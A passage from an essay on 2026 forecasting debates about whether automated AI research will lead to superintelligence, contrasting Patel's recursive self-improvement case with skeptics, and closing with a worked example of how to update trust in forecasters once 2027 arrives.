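Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question a different step, the one from automated AI research to superintelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as the AI Futures Project's revision, they take the automation of AI research seriously and expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they don't assume that superintelligence will follow. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended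 ones, and they expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on people and organisations than on capabilities.

Patel's case for superintelligence by 2030 depends on AI crossing that chasm. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he argues that AI research, like mathematics, has many checkable measures of progress, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters a new video game. AI could therefore become very good at AI research while remaining poor at most other jobs. Patel admits that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. He expects the learning methods such an AI discovers to work far beyond the tests used to find them, as happened with the transformer, which researchers invented for translation. He thinks this would compress all the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into one year. Those models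 appeared about six years apart, so the pace he describes is roughly three times the one METR measured.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that most of the work is defining a measure that AI can't game and collecting the data to improve on it. Patel responds by citing a study he helped fund, which compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and generate more. An automated AI researcher could plausibly do that work. But the study covers only pretraining, and filtering internet text is very different from obtaining the unwritten knowledge of people who build chip factories or run large projects.

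Some of this disagreement will be tested soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Mowshowitz warns that if 2027 passes quietly, some people will say this discredits everyone who took an early explosion seriously. How much credibility each person loses should depend on the probability they gave. Suppose a reader equally trusts two forecasters, one who gives SAR in 2027 a 60% chance and another who gives it 20%. If SAR doesn't arrive that year, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, the reader should trust the second twice as much as the first. If it does arrive, the reader should trust the first three times as much as the second.
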